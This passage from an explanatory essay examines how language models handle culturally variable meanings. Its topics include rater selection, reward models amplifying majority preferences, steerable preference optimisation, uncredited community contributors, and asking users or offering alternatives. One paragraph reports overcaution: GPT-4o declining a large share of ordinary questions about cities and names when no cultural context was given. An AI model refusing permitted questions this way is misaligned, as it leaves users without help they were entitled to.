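Anyone who uses native preferences or community review has to decide which natives to ask. *CARE* drew most of its ratings from two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. It also treats Arab culture as a single unit, although Arabic speakers from different countries can disagree sharply about the same story.

Training can also turn a small majority into a rule. Many reward models, including the one in *CRISP*, give each answer a score r and assume that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

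P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 per cent of Indonesian raters prefer a story in which the jasmine is peaceful, and that the other 40 per cent, all of them Javanese, prefer one in which it is eerie. The peaceful version then scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training that strongly rewards higher scores would push the model to write the peaceful version nearly every time, rather than six times in ten. It would do so even when the story takes place in a Javanese home, which is the kind of error that native raters' preferences are supposed to prevent.

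Recording which group each rater belongs to would help. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to balance the preferences of sub-communities, which improved reward models for minority groups by up to 7 points across seven countries. The data covered conversations and opinions, not symbolism, but the same method could keep Javanese and Papuan readings of jasmine separate. Someone would still have to decide which groups to recognise, and the model would still need to know which group a story is for.

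### Who supplies the knowledge

All of these remedies except the simplest prompts use knowledge from people in the community. Some of these people are paid, as the readers of the Indian stories were, but others are probably unaware that they have contributed. Native speakers writing questions for *CARE* took inspiration from posts about culture shock on sites such as Reddit and Zhihu, and CultureBank also gathered its norms from online communities. Nothing suggests that the people who wrote the posts received money or credit, although companies may profit from models that their experiences improved.

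Some descriptions would remain unacceptable even with payment, such as those of the restricted places at Uluru. A community may reasonably prefer that a model contain less information about it, and a developer can find that out only by asking before collecting data.

### Asking the user

When a meaning depends on the reader, the model can ask who the reader is. A user who wants a story about a grandfather in Indonesia may know that it is for a Javanese nephew, and can say so in a few words. The model would then not have to guess, and developers would not have to choose one meaning for the whole country.

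In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. This caution is defensible, because the right answer depends on the country, but few people would put up with a chatbot that declined so often. A model also cannot ask the user about every flower and dish in a story.

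Offering alternatives interrupts the user less. The model could write the story with the smell of frying shallots instead of jasmine, then add a note that jasmine would make the scene eerie for many Javanese readers, in case the user wants that effect. For the green hat, it could mention the joke about unfaithful wives and suggest a navy hat, without refusing the request. In both cases, the user gets something usable and learns about the association.

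Both approaches assume the user can choose well. Someone who asks for gift ideas for a Chinese friend may be relying on the model because they don't know the customs, and may pick the green hat from a list of three if its meaning isn't explained. Both approaches also require the model to detect that the detail matters, and a model that describes jasmine as a harbinger of peace has no basis for asking the user about it.
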